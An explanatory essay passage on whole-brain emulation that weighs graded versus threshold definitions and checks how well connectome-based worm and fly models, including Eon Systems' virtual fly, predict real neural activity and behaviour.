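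Maximilian Schons, who led the 2025 report, goes further toward the graded view in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (2025), written for general readers. He says that the higher a model scores, the stronger the case for calling it an emulation. He puts large language models at the bottom of his table, as simulations detached from biology. Above "faithful emulation" he adds a row for "complete" emulation, which can include any amount of further detail, down to the random movements of molecules. A team could therefore always move up a scale like this by adding more detail to its model.

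Moving up the scale isn't always progress, though, because the scales measure how much biological detail a model contains, whether or not it needs that detail. If brains have scale separation, adding individual molecules to a model that already worked at the level of compartments would raise its score and its computing requirements but might not change its behavior.

### Where the minimum lies

Zanichelli and colleagues do set one threshold on their scales, the "minimal brain emulation", and they class any model below it as a simulation. According to the report's website, *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a minimal brain emulation must include approximately all the neurons, follow an accurate synapse-level connectome, represent a diversity of cell types, use at least point neurons and run at the timescale of spikes.

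Because the report measures accuracy separately, a model could qualify as an emulation and still be very inaccurate. Conversely, a statistical program that forecasts the next few seconds of a fish's brain activity from the last few might predict well but not qualify as an emulation, because it simulates no neurons.

The position of the line differs between the website and the full report. The website's list leaves out plasticity and neuromodulation, but the full report's table puts the label "minimal brain emulation" beside the most demanding row, which requires neurons modeled in compartments and connections that grow and disappear. The requirements in Schons's guide are similarly demanding and also include a virtual body, though he notes that no official definition exists.

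Even the meaning of "whole brain" varies. The full report requires at least 90% of the brain's neurons, while the website requires 95% of the neurons across 95% of the brain's volume. The fly model of Shiu and colleagues includes 127,400 of the 139,255 neurons in the connectome of the adult fly brain, or about 91.5%, which meets the first definition but not the second.

The fly model comes close to qualifying as a minimal brain emulation under the website's list, with the 90% threshold. It has an accurate connectome and enough point neurons, and it runs at the speed of spikes. It lacks the required diversity of cell types, because its neurons differ only in their wiring and in whether they excite or inhibit others. Giving a few classes of neuron their own electrical constants might be enough to pass, but the list has no minimum number of classes.

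So experts, in some cases the same ones, have put the line in several places within a few months. This could happen because nothing in the biology fixes the line, or because a natural line exists and nobody has found it yet, so the disagreement alone can't show whether there is one. It does mean that "minimal brain emulation" is, for now, a threshold that its authors chose.

### Two models that cannot be ranked

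The seven scales also make it difficult to measure progress with a single measure. In the table, the fly model scores 3 for wiring, 2 for its share of neurons, 1 for cell types, 0 for plasticity, 2 for its neuron model, 0 for neuromodulation and 2 for timing. Four of these properties are enough to compare it with the Blue Brain Project's model of a column of rat cortex, which had about 10,000 neurons with elaborate shapes.

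| Property | Fly model | Cortical column |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wiring | 3 | 2 at most |
| Share of neurons | 2 | 0 |
| Neuron model | 2 | 3 |
| Timing | 2 | 2 at least |

The column can't score 3 for wiring because nobody had a connectome to build it from. As Schons notes, the largest piece of rodent brain imaged in enough detail is about one cubic millimetre, so rodent models have to assume which neurons connect. The column is also a tiny fraction of a brain. The project later published a rat model with 4.2 million neurons, but that was less than 10% of the brain and would score only 1 for its share of neurons. However, the column's neurons have branches and compartments, while the fly model's are single points.

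The fly model scores higher on wiring and coverage, but the column model represents each neuron in more detail, so neither is better overall unless someone decides how much each property matters. The column model's scores for cell types, plasticity and neuromodulation can't change this, because each model already trails the other on at least one property.

Mathematicians call this kind of ranking a partial ordering. Write a model's scores as a list, a = (a₁, …, a₇). Then model a ranks at least as high as model b when

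aᵢ ≥ bᵢ for every property i

and it ranks strictly higher if it is also ahead on at least one. The ordering is "partial" because some pairs have no ranking. It still allows some clear judgements. If somebody added short-term plasticity to the fly model and left everything else alone, the new version would outrank the old one, and nobody would need to say how important plasticity is.

Unranked pairs are normal with this many properties. Seven scales with four steps each allow 16,384 different lists of scores. The chance that one of two randomly picked lists scores at least as high as the other on every scale is only about 7%. Real models aren't random, and a rich laboratory may improve several properties together, so the true figure could be much higher. But model builders also have limited computing power and data, and often gain detail in one place by giving it up in another, as in the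 fly model and the cortical column.

One way to force a ranking is to give each property a weight and add up the weighted scores. Suppose the column gets 2 for wiring and 2 for timing, and leave out the three properties on which it has no score here. The fly model's lead is then

(weight of wiring) + 2 × (weight of coverage) − (weight of neuron model)

With equal weights, the fly model is ahead by 2. If a researcher wants to know how the branches of a single neuron process signals, and gives the neuron model more than three times the weight of the other properties, the column moves ahead. Neither weighting is a mistake, because they suit different goals, and Carboncopies would judge each model by its own goal.

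Adding up the scores also assumes that all the steps are the same size, which nothing in the table supports. Dividing a neuron into compartments can multiply the computation it needs by a thousand or more, so someone might reasonably number the steps for neuron models 0, 1, 2 and 10. With equal weights, the column would then lead by 5. The partial ordering wouldn't change, since it depends only on which step is higher. A single fidelity score depends on all these choices but doesn't show them, and two laboratories could each publish a score that ranked its own model first.

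A minimum standard needs no weights, because a model must reach a set level on every property. But this means that high scores on some properties can't make up for a small shortfall on another. A model with excellent neurons, full plasticity and 85% of the brain would fail, while a much cruder one with 90% might pass. This is a good reason to publish all seven scores alongside any pass or fail result.

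The graded view is most convincing when it allows that models can be only partially ordered by fidelity. This complicates the simplest version of the view, in which one of any two models must have more fidelity than the other. There are several kinds of progress, and they can come in different orders. One group may complete a connectome long before it has realistic neurons, and another may do the reverse. Each scale can have its own milestones, but they don't form a single series.

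### The argument from small changes

Another argument for degrees applies even on a single scale. If someone deleted one of the roughly 50 million synapses in a model that everyone accepts as an emulation of a fly, it would be strange to say that the model had stopped being an emulation. Each further deletion is just as small. If no single deletion makes the difference, there seems to be no point at which the model stops being an emulation.

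This is a version of an ancient puzzle, the sorites paradox, which asks how many grains can be taken from a heap of sand before it is no longer a heap. Written out in steps, it shows what is wrong with pushing the argument too far:

1. The model with all 50 million synapses is an emulation.
2. If a model with n synapses is an emulation, so is the model with one fewer.
3. Therefore the model with no synapses at all is an emulation.

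The conclusion is plainly false, so if the first step is true, the second must fail somewhere. Some philosophers think there is an exact boundary that nobody can know, and others think that in the middle of the series it is neither true nor false that the model is an emulation. On either view, the two ends of the series still differ.

The second step is also partly a claim about how brains work, so evidence could show that it is false. Suppose a single neuron in the fly model has its excitatory synapses activated together, with one more added on each attempt. Each added synapse raises the peak voltage by the same tiny amount, but the neuron doesn't fire until the count reaches about 160, when a single addition is enough to trigger it. A whole brain model might similarly lose thousands of synapses with little effect before one more deletion removed an ability.

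Single neurons matter more than single synapses, especially in small animals. A roundworm has only about 300 neurons. In Eon Systems' virtual fly, cells called DNa01 and DNa02 control steering, and without them the brain could no longer turn the body. A living fly would probably lose less. Eon points out that a fly has more than 1,000 descending neurons, which carry signals from the brain toward the body and work in networks with partly overlapping roles. The claim that no single part makes a difference is therefore more plausible for synapses in a large brain than for neurons in a worm.

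Even then, losing an ability is different from ceasing to be an emulation. A fly that can't turn is still a fly, and a model that accurately reproduced its damaged brain would be an emulation of that fly. But the same model would fail the 2008 criterion for a species generic emulation, which requires the species' full range of behaviour. Whether there is a sharp boundary depends partly on what the test measures. A test for one specified behaviour can have a definite result even if the model changes one synapse at a time.

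The argument supports only the claim that "emulation" probably has a blurred boundary, and many cases are still clearly on one side or the other. Izhikevich's 2005 network had as many neurons as a human brain, but they were wired at random, so it clearly wasn't an emulation of anyone. A model that matched a particular fly's neural activity, habits and learning in every test, through the same internal mechanisms, would be an emulation on any reasonable definition. The fly model of Shiu and colleagues is somewhere in between.

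A chosen threshold can still be useful when the boundary is blurred. Countries set an age of adulthood although nobody matures overnight, and the rule works because everyone can check it. If researchers agreed on a minimum standard for emulating an insect, laboratories could commit to it before they knew their results, and funders could tell whether they had succeeded. People who hold the graded view can accept such milestones while denying that anything special happens in the model when it crosses the threshold.

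Teams may aim merely to reach the threshold. A group that has modelled 89% of a brain's neurons could reach 90% by adding crude copies of neighbouring neurons, then announce a whole-brain model without learning anything new about the brain. That claim might also stop being true if the definition changed, as the gap between the 90% and 95% thresholds shows.

### Is "partial upload" too broad?

*No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* objects that the term "partial upload" would cover every model built on anatomical wiring data. The public would then have no way to tell how far away a real fly upload was.

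A defender can reply by setting a minimum standard for a partial upload, such as including 90% of a brain's neurons and following an accurate connectome. The second brain model in Eon's demonstration would not qualify, because it covers only the fly's visual motion system, with 64 cell types. Blue Brain's cortical column would meet neither requirement. The standard would exclude most models that draw on anatomy, so the word "partial" would remain meaningful.

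However, the 2024 model by Shiu and colleagues would pass, and the critics are right about this. If Eon's fly is a partial upload in this sense, so was that model. Eon added a simulated body and connected the model to it, which changes none of the seven construction scores by a full step. Under Schons's standard, which does require a virtual body, Eon made progress on one of seven requirements.

The defender could instead accept that the term is broad and insist that people state the degree. A house is "partly built" whether it has only its foundations or lacks only a front door, so buyers ask how much is left to do. Similarly, describing the fly model as a partial emulation with an accurate connectome, identical point neurons and no learning would be informative and hard to misunderstand.

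The graded view does not support Andregg's headline, though. A person who has read three chapters of a novel has partly read it, but would be wrong to say "I've read it". Similarly, if uploading comes in degrees, the unqualified claim "we've uploaded a fruit fly" suggests a degree near the top of the scale. Andregg did list limitations in the same announcement, including that the fly can't form long-term memories. Even so, anyone who takes the graded view seriously should object to the headline almost as strongly as the critics do.

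Unlike "emulation", "upload" also suggests that the whole animal has been transferred to a computer. Jonathan Birch, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, says in *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer* that nobody should ever speak of an "uploaded animal", because even a successful whole brain emulation leaves out the rest of the animal. The word also implies that the model copies a single animal, whereas the virtual fly combines data from several.

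A defender of "partial upload" would therefore have to show that the model resembles the scanned fly more than it resembles other flies. A slight difference would be enough, since the claim is only about degree. Nobody has shown this for Eon's fly, and high scores on all seven construction scales wouldn't show it, because none of them measures which fly the model resembles. "Partial emulation" requires no such evidence and is the better term for what Shiu and colleagues built.

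## How well wiring diagrams predict the activity of worm and fly brains

People who expect a definite milestone and people who expect gradual improvement disagree about whether any known level of detail would be enough for an emulation. Experiments can address this directly for the connectome, because wiring is the part of a small nervous system that researchers can measure most completely. Biologists have had a map of the worm's wiring for forty years, but nobody has built a worm model that the field accepts as an emulation. If wiring and a simple neuron model were enough, building one ought to be easy.

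### OpenWorm and its predecessors

John White and his colleagues published the first map of the worm's wiring in 1986, after 15 years of work that included hand-tracing neurons on printed micrographs. It listed about 5,000 chemical synapses, 600 gap junctions and 2,000 contacts between neurons and muscles. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the map was a composite of five animals: three adult hermaphrodites, a larva and an adult male. In 2011, *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* reported a major gap in the map of the nerve cord along the worm's belly. Earlier researchers had filled it by assuming that some of the traced neurons were typical of others.

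Biologists have since produced about ten more worm connectomes, and they differ from one another. Two hermaphrodites of the same age share most of the places where neurons touch, but as many as 40 to 50% of their synaptic connections can be different. A model built from one worm's wiring would therefore make some errors in predicting another worm's neural activity, even if everything else in the model were right.

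Early modellers had the worm's wiring diagram but few of the values needed to simulate it. In 2004 a group at Hiroshima University released a virtual worm that responded to a poke on the head. The group didn't know the electrical properties of the neurons, so it used machine learning to find values that made the virtual worm react like a real one, according to a 2025 history of the field in the magazine Asterisk.

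OpenWorm, started in 2011, was much more ambitious. Its volunteers and academics wanted a complete, realistic, open-source simulation of the worm, from ion channels up to behaviour. One part of the software generates models of the nervous system, using either integrate-and-fire neurons or detailed neurons divided into compartments, and another simulates the body. But electrode recordings existed for only a small subset of the worm's ion channels, so the team had to estimate the others from related channels in other species. The virtual worm can crawl, but it can't yet follow a chemical trail, seek out a preferred temperature or learn, as living worms do.

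According to the Asterisk article, whose author is also working on a worm simulation, OpenWorm has made no substantial progress toward a whole-brain simulation in the past ten years because of a lack of data. A parallel project, Nemaload, was meant to collect such data by using light to switch neurons on and off in living worms. Its founder, David Dalrymple, wrote in 2011 that he would be "Extremely Surprised" if the problem were still open in 2020, but he abandoned the project in 2012.

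This history doesn't show that wiring is insufficient. The modellers lacked the strength of each synapse, the properties of each neuron and good recordings to check their results against, and few people were working on the problem. Any of these could make a model fail. A better test would be to measure how signals travel through living worms and compare the results with predictions from the wiring.

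### Stimulating the worm one neuron at a time

Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) carried out this test in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*. They bred worms in which every neuron contained a protein that activates the cell under purple light and an indicator that glows when calcium enters. They held each worm still, aimed a laser at one neuron for a third to half a second, and watched which other neurons responded, moving on to another neuron every 30 seconds. They recorded 113 worms for up to 40 minutes each.

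The result was a map of 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of all possible pairs in the head. Pooled across the animals, the recordings included 186 of the head's 188 neurons, although no single recording included that many. In 1,310 pairs, or 6%, stimulating the first neuron produced a response in the second that was reliable enough to pass a strict statistical test. Pairs joined directly by a synapse were more likely to pass than pairs connected only through other neurons. But a large fraction of the directly wired pairs reliably showed no response.

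A signal can reach a neuron by many routes, so the number of synapses between two cells isn't a fair prediction of how one affects the other. Randi and colleagues therefore simulated the network, taking the connection strengths from the connectome, the signs (excitatory or inhibitory) from gene activity, and the timing from common assumptions. They stimulated each simulated neuron in turn and compared the responses with those of the living worms, using the standard measure

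R² = 1 − Σ(measured − predicted)² / Σ(measured − average)²

A perfect prediction scores 1, and predicting the average response for every pair scores 0. The wiring-based simulation scored below 0, so across all pairs it did worse than predicting the average. Pairs with large predicted responses still tended to have larger measured ones, but the simulation predicted almost no response in some pairs where the real response was large.

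To test whether the simulation matched the measurements poorly only because its connections had the wrong strengths and signs, Randi and colleagues adjusted both to fit the measurements as well as possible, without adding any connection missing from the wiring diagram. The agreement improved but remained poor.

They then tested mutant worms that have trouble releasing neuropeptides and some other chemicals from small packets called dense-core vesicles. These chemicals can drift to neurons that share no synapse with the sender, so a wiring diagram doesn't show where they go. If the chemicals cause part of the mismatch, the mutants should fit the wiring better than normal worms do. They did, although the fit was still poor. In 53 pairs of neurons, a signal that passed reliably in normal worms was reliably absent in the mutants. One neuron, called RID, has only a few weak outgoing synapses,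 but stimulating it produced strong responses in three types of neuron that the wiring-based simulation predicted would not respond. In the mutants those responses were weak or missing. Some of these chemical signals took effect in less than a second, so modellers can't treat them all as slow background changes.

The experiment has limitations. The worms were immobilised, and even when free, their added genes slowed them to 0.02 to 0.03 millimetres a second, compared with 0.15 for ordinary worms. The simulation's assumptions about timing could also be wrong, which would make the wiring look less informative than it is. But the missing responses between directly wired neurons, and the strong responses to RID, don't depend on any simulation.

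Randi and colleagues also tried to predict which neurons become active together without stimulation. Raw synapse counts did poorly, the wiring-based simulation did somewhat better, and a simulation based on the measured signals did best.

For the worm, then, wiring combined with standard assumptions about neurons isn't detailed enough. A defender of milestones can reply that the missing ingredient, neuropeptides, has a finite number of parts. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the worm's genes encode more than 300 neuropeptides, and that biologists have identified 461 pairs of a peptide and a receptor it activates. A model that included them might fit much better, but no simulation that Zanichelli and colleagues reviewed includes neuropeptides, and the mutants' poor fit suggests that other things are missing too.

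### Worm models since 2024

Zhao and colleagues' BAAIWorm (2024) is the most complete attempt to connect a worm's brain, body and surroundings. The virtual worm zigzags toward a chemical attractant, as real worms do. Removing the branches of its neurons, or the synapses and gap junctions, disrupts the network's activity and impairs forward movement, so the movement depends on the modelled nervous system.

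But the model's activity comes partly from fitting. Zhao and colleagues let an optimisation program choose synaptic properties that reproduced activity seen in real worms, without holding each synapse strictly to the sign its neurotransmitter implies. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the model's correlations between neurons differed from the recorded ones by a mean squared error of 0.076. The square root is about 0.28, a sizeable typical error on a scale from −1 to 1. Because the program selected values to reproduce such activity, the score is better evidence that the fitting worked than that the model could predict activity it had never been fitted to. The model also reproduces only one behaviour.

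Simeon and colleagues (2024) trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms, without using the wiring, to predict each next moment of activity from the moments before. The best predictions held up for about 20 seconds. Extrapolating from how the error fell as they added data, they estimated that predictions lasting nine times as long would require recordings from roughly 8,400 worms. These networks are simulations, not emulations, but they set a baseline that wiring-based models should be able to beat, and few modellers have compared the two.

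Researchers have begun to test more recent worm models against Randi and colleagues' map. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics*, published in December 2025, describes a model of a core group of neurons that control crawling. The modellers stimulated the simulated neurons one at a time and compared the responses with the measured ones. With no stimulus, the simulated network settled into a state in which the neurons for forward movement were more active than those for reversing, a bias that an earlier study had also found in the worm.

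Other work has made existing models run faster. *Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi* (Rosen, Gaurav and Yi, 2026) ran OpenWorm's model of all 302 neurons on a single Intel chip designed for spiking networks, where it ran 514 to 1,211 times faster than on the usual software. *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* (Wang, Theilman and colleagues, 2025) had already fitted the fly model of Shiu and colleagues onto 12 such chips. Both teams checked their results against other simulations of the same model, not against living animals. Faster simulations make it practical to try many parameter settings, but they don't correct any errors in the original model.

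### From taste neurons to a moving proboscis

The fly model of Shiu and colleagues does surprisingly well for something so simple. Its neurons are identical, and one constant converts synapse counts into connection strengths. Shiu and colleagues made a neuron inhibitory if more than half of its output sites appeared to release GABA or glutamate, and made all the others excitatory, including those that release dopamine or serotonin.

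In each experiment, Shiu and colleagues made a chosen set of sensory neurons fire at random moments with a fixed average rate, simulated one second of activity, and repeated this 30 times. When they activated the sugar-sensing neurons on one side, the motor neuron that lifts the proboscis responded more strongly on the opposite side. This fits the behaviour of living flies, which curve the proboscis toward the food. When they shuffled the connection strengths at random, the motor neuron responded in only 1 of 100 simulations, compared with all of them under the real wiring. The response therefore depends on the fly's own connections, not just on a large network with the right mix of strengths.

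They next silenced the simulated neurons one at a time to find which ones feeding depended on, and tested some of the predictions in living flies by using light to switch the same neurons on or off. For example, they predicted that silencing any one of six neurons would make flies less likely to extend the proboscis to water, and this was true of five. They predicted that silencing any one of five others would make no difference, and this was true of four.

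Two results are more impressive because they would have been hard to guess from a quick look at the wiring. In the model, a group of taste neurons called Ir94e suppressed feeding, though not enough to cancel a strong sugar signal. Experiments confirmed both predictions, although biologists had thought these neurons attracted flies to low concentrations of salt. The other result involves two groups of sensory neurons in the antenna that connect to the same grooming neuron, one with 103 synapses and the other with 78. Judging by these counts, the groups should have similar effects, but in the simulation only the first activated the grooming neuron strongly, and recordings from flies showed the same. In the model, three inhibitory neurons cancel out the second group's input, but Shiu and colleagues had not yet tested this explanation in flies.

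The failures also seem to come from what the model leaves out. A neuron called Phantom makes living flies extend the proboscis, but it had no such effect in the model. Phantom is probably inhibitory, and may work by silencing another inhibitory neuron that normally holds the response back. The model's neurons start out silent, so silencing one has no effect. Another neuron, Usnea, matters for feeding in flies but not in the model. Disabling a gene that Usnea needs to make neuropeptides had the same effect on flies as silencing the whole neuron, which suggests that Usnea works partly through chemical signals the model does not include.

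### What the 91% and 95% measure

The "91% behavior accuracy" in Andregg's announcement matches a figure in the paper by Shiu and colleagues. They compared 164 of the model's predictions with experiments on living flies, and 91% of them agreed with the results. Most of the 164 were yes-or-no predictions about particular neurons, such as whether a cell responds to sugar or whether activating it moves the proboscis. The figure doesn't mean that the model reproduces 91% of a fly's behaviour.

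The press has also used a figure of 95%. Shiu and colleagues don't give this as an accuracy, but it can be calculated from their largest experiment. They activated 106 types of neuron in living flies and recorded which types made the flies extend the part of the proboscis that the motor neuron lifts.

| | Flies extended it | Flies did not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model predicted extension | 10 | 1 |
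| Model predicted none | 4 | 91 |

The model was right about 101 of the 106 neuron types, or 95%. Because most types don't cause the proboscis to extend, answering "no" every time would have been right about 92 of them, or 87%. The model found 10 of the 14 types that did cause extension, with one false alarm. This is a good result for a model with a single fitted parameter, though less impressive than 95% suggests. Without this experiment, the model's overall accuracy falls from 91% to 84%.

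The paper's 95% figure is the share of predictions that stayed the same when Shiu and colleagues made every connection in the model 30% stronger. The altered model's accuracy against real flies was 88%.

These percentages can't be compared with the poor scores for the worm. The worm's R² depends on the size of the response in every pair of neurons, whereas most of the fly tests needed only a yes-or-no prediction about circuits chosen partly because biologists already understood them. If the worm test had been yes-or-no, a model that predicted no detectable signal anywhere would have matched 94% of the results. The fly tests also involve little of the brain. Strong sugar stimulation activates only 455 of the model's 127,400 neurons. Shiu and colleagues also say that the model's firing rates are unlikely to be accurate.

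Wiring may in fact predict activity better in flies than in worms, because worms rely heavily on neuropeptides and most of their neurons don't spike. But nobody has stimulated a fly's neurons one by one across the whole brain, so there is no comparable test. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome*, a mathematical analysis from 2024, found that activity in the fly's network is best described by small groups of neurons that work largely independently, so that stimulating one group has little effect outside it. If living brains work this way, modellers could validate a fly model one circuit at a time. The analysis started from the wiring, though, so this finding still has to be tested by stimulating real neurons.

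### A visual system trained to detect motion

Shiu and colleagues gave every neuron the same properties. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (2024), Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues instead gave each type of neuron its own properties, chosen so that the circuit could do its job. They modelled the part of the fly's brain that detects visual motion, with 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. The connectome fixed which neurons connect and with how many synapses. Each type of neuron had an adjustable resting voltage and time constant, and each kind of connection between types had an adjustable strength per synapse. This left 734 unknown numbers, compared with more than a million without the connectome.

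To find those numbers, Lappalainen and colleagues used methods for training artificial neural networks to train the model on naturalistic video, with the task of estimating how each part of the image was moving. A second, smaller network computed the estimate from only the model's activity at a single instant. Detecting motion requires comparing one moment with another, so the comparison had to happen in the fly model.

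The training used no recordings from flies, so existing recordings provided an independent test. Lappalainen and colleagues trained 50 versions of the model and compared the best ten with results from 26 earlier studies. Some visual neurons respond more strongly when light increases, and others when it decreases. Biologists already knew this preference for 32 of the neuron types in the model, and the typical prediction across the trained versions was correct for all 32. The version that performed best at the motion task got 30 right. The models also predicted the correct direction preferences for T4 and T5, the fly's best-known motion-detecting neurons, and correctly predicted no direction preference in the neurons that feed into them.

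Most of the success in predicting which neurons prefer brightening or dimming came from the wiring and the signs. Models with the same wiring but random values for the 734 numbers also predicted those preferences accurately, but they poorly predicted which neurons respond to motion and in which direction. Models trained on the same task but given only the connections between cell types, not the detailed wiring, predicted neural activity poorly. Accurate predictions about motion required both the wiring and the training.

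These predictions cover what each type of neuron responds to most strongly, not its activity from moment to moment. The model is also at most an emulation of part of the brain. Its wiring is pieced together from several reconstructions and repeated across the eye as if every patch were identical. A more serious obstacle to extending the method is that modellers need to know what the circuit is for. Scientists have studied motion detection in flies for decades, but for much of the fly's brain, nobody could specify a task to train the model on.

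### The male fly's nerve cord

The virtual flies that spread online in September 2026 used a newer connectome of a male fly's whole central nervous system. The research institute HHMI Janelia released it, with Google helping to process the images. Zanichelli and colleagues had listed the reconstruction a year before the virtual flies spread.

Its main addition, as Mineault explains, is the ventral nerve cord. The female brain that Shiu and colleagues used has no nerve cord, and the neurons that descend from the brain into the cord are incomplete. They chose to study feeding partly because the motor neurons for the proboscis are inside the brain. For grooming, they could follow the signal only as far as the descending neurons. Researchers had nerve cord connectomes from other flies, so to trace a signal from the brain to a leg they had to match neurons between animals. Researchers can now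 trace it through a single nervous system, which also makes it easier to connect a brain model to a virtual body.

The male connectome also gives modellers a second complete brain. They can rerun the feeding experiments on it to test whether the successful predictions depended on peculiarities of one female fly. But it is the same kind of data as the female connectome and has the same gaps.

### How the same wiring can behave differently

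Suppose a population of identical neurons excites itself. Each neuron receives two synapses from others in the population, and each synapse passes on a certain fraction of the sender's activity, called the gain. If r is the population's activity, then from one moment to the next

r(t+1) = (number of synapses) × (gain) × r(t)

With a gain of 0.4, the product is 2 × 0.4 = 0.8, so activity that starts at 100 falls to 80, then 64, and reaches about 11 after ten steps. With a gain of 0.6, the product is 1.2, and activity rises to 120, then 144, and passes 600 after ten steps. Real neurons have a maximum firing rate, so the growth would level off and the population would stay active. An electron microscope would show the same two synapses per neuron in both populations, even though only the second can retain a trace of its input.

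In a network of many populations, r is a list of activities and the rule becomes r(t+1) = GW r(t), where W is the connectome's table of signed synapse counts and G contains the gains. The connectome supplies most of W but none of G. Each eigenvalue of GW is the factor by which one of the network's natural patterns of activity grows or shrinks at each step, so activity dies away if every eigenvalue is smaller than 1 in size.

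If the true gain were close to 0.5 in the example, even a small measurement error would give the wrong answer. The feeding predictions of Shiu and colleagues were much less sensitive to such errors. Making every connection 30% weaker lowered the accuracy only to 85%, although they compensated by driving the sensory neurons harder. Taste signals probably travel mostly forward, from sensory neurons to motor neurons, so an error isn't multiplied repeatedly around a loop. Circuits that keep a memory or a sense of direction depend more on loops, but Shiu and colleagues cite a similar integrate-and-fire model that accurately reproduced activity in the fly's internal compass, a ring of neurons.

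The model's predictions also depend on which connections excite and which inhibit. Glutamate can do either in flies, and Shiu and colleagues assumed that it always inhibits. When they assumed the opposite and kept the wiring the same, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding in the model, and the false alarm rate in the 106-type experiment rose from 1% to 16%.

Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) demonstrated the reverse problem in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*. They simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell circuit that drives rhythmic stomach movements in crabs and lobsters, varying the synapse strengths and cell properties. Very different combinations produced almost indistinguishable rhythms. A model that matches an animal's activity may therefore have the wrong values, and could stop matching when conditions change. The result also offers some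 encouragement for emulation, because if many combinations work, modellers may not need to find a particular animal's exact values.

In *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) investigated how much information beyond the wiring is needed to predict a network's activity. They built an artificial "teacher" network to represent a brain and trained a "student" network to reproduce its activity. The student had the teacher's exact wiring but had to learn the properties of the neurons. The wiring often constrained the activity only weakly, so a student's activity could differ widely from the teacher's. But when the student also had to match recordings from a small subset of the teacher's neurons, the activity of its other neurons tended to match too.

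This suggests that modellers might not need to record every neuron to build a good emulation. However, the result comes from an ideal case, in which the student has the complete wiring and the right kind of equations. The worm is further from that ideal than a circuit in the fly's eye, because its neurons communicate through chemicals that haven't been mapped.

### What the models leave out

Of all the omissions, leaving out neuromodulators has the clearest evidence against it, which comes from the mutant worms and from Usnea. The fly model treats dopamine, serotonin and octopamine neurons, about 7% of the total, as ordinary excitatory cells.

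Neither fly model includes plasticity. Lappalainen and colleagues used training to estimate the unknown synapse strengths in their visual model, but that training doesn't represent how a fly learns. Plasticity matters even when an animal isn't learning anything new, because past experience may have left similar-looking synapses with different strengths.

The images behind the female fly connectome don't reveal gap junctions, so Shiu and colleagues left them out of their model. Worm connectomes include gap junctions but often miss some, and Zanichelli and colleagues suggest making a new map at a resolution high enough to find them reliably. The problem seems to be more in detecting gap junctions than in knowing how to model them, since BAAIWorm already simulates them.

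Internal state includes hunger, thirst and arousal. Shiu and colleagues kept living flies in a dry chamber for three hours before testing whether they would respond to water. The simulated fly can't become thirsty, so modellers would have to represent thirst by changing the activity of its water-sensing neurons by hand. State may also explain why, in experiments by Randi and colleagues, a neuron sometimes responded to a stimulation on one occasion but not to the same stimulation on the next, and why the response occasionally changed sign.

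### How much of each brain researchers have recorded

If recordings from part of a brain can make up for some of what the wiring leaves out, it matters how much of each brain researchers can record. In one of the largest worm datasets, Atanas and colleagues (2023) recorded about 150 head neurons, half of the nervous system, in roughly 60 freely moving worms. Each session lasted 16 minutes, with fewer than two measurements a second. In flies, calcium imaging can record tens of thousands of the brain's roughly 140,000 neurons at once. Researchers can record a larger share of the brain in larval zebrafish than in worms or flies, but the zebrafish wiring diagram isn't finished.

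Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's artificial networks suggest that recording half a nervous system might be more than enough, but their recordings and wiring came from the same system. For real animals, datasets that combine the two from one individual are exceptionally rare, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. Worm modellers usually fit the activity of some animals to the wiring of others. Because up to half of the connections differ between individuals, they often can't tell whether an error comes from the wrong parameters or from wiring that doesn't match the recorded worm.

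## Which tests could show that an animal has been emulated

Most of the experiments on wiring diagrams compared a model's neurons with an animal's. The public usually sees brain models differently, through a virtual body that walks, eats or plays a game. Lifelike behaviour of this kind is weak evidence of emulation, because there are many other ways to produce it. The strength of a piece of evidence can be written as a ratio:

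P(result | the model is a good emulation) / P(result | it is not)

A test result that is just as likely without an emulation as with one shouldn't change anyone's mind about whether the animal has been emulated. A useful test is therefore one that other kinds of model would probably fail.

### Eon's embodied fly

In Eon's March 2026 video, the virtual fly follows taste cues toward food. It stops to clean its antennae when virtual dust builds up, walks on, and eats. The body is an existing simulation called NeuroMechFly, which has 87 independent joints and a shape taken from an X-ray scan of a real fly. Eon Systems connected it to the brain model of Shiu and colleagues in a loop with four parts:

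1. Events in the virtual world activate matching sensory neurons in the brain model. Sugar on a leg activates taste neurons, and dust activates touch neurons in the antennae.
2. The brain model calculates how this activity spreads over the next 15 milliseconds.
3. The software reads the activity of a few descending neurons, and of a motor neuron for the proboscis, and converts it into simple commands such as "turn" or "feed".
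4. The body carries out the commands for 15 milliseconds. Its movement changes what the sensory neurons receive, and the loop starts again.

Eon says the 15-millisecond exchange may be too slow for some behaviours. A fruit fly beats its wings about 200 times a second, so it would complete about three wingbeats between updates.

In Eon's brain model, one type of descending neuron sets the forward speed and two others set the direction. A separate controller, trained in advance to imitate walking flies, moves the legs. In a living fly, according to *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet*, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord do this, and Eon's system includes none of them. Eon compares its descending neurons to a car's steering wheel, accelerator and brake, which let an observer predict where the car will go without simulating the engine.

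Vision affects the fly's behaviour even less. Eon passes activity from the visual model of Lappalainen and colleagues into the brain model, but calls this input somewhat "decorative" because it has little influence on behaviour. Carboncopies adds that the glowing neurons displayed beside the fly come from this visual model. If so, the neurons that viewers saw had very little effect on the fly's movements.

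*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* argues that the video would look much the same if the connectome were replaced by a short script that made the fly groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, and otherwise walk forward. NeuroMechFly's developers had already published footage of similar behaviour without using a connectome. Carboncopies argues that the surroundings may be so simple that only one action is correct at each moment. The trained body can also turn a noisy or badly timed command into a normal-looking step.

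The shuffling experiment of Shiu and colleagues suggests that the connectome's real wiring does help explain why sugar makes Eon's fly feed. But they had already found this without a body, and the video adds almost no evidence for it, because the script would produce the same scene.

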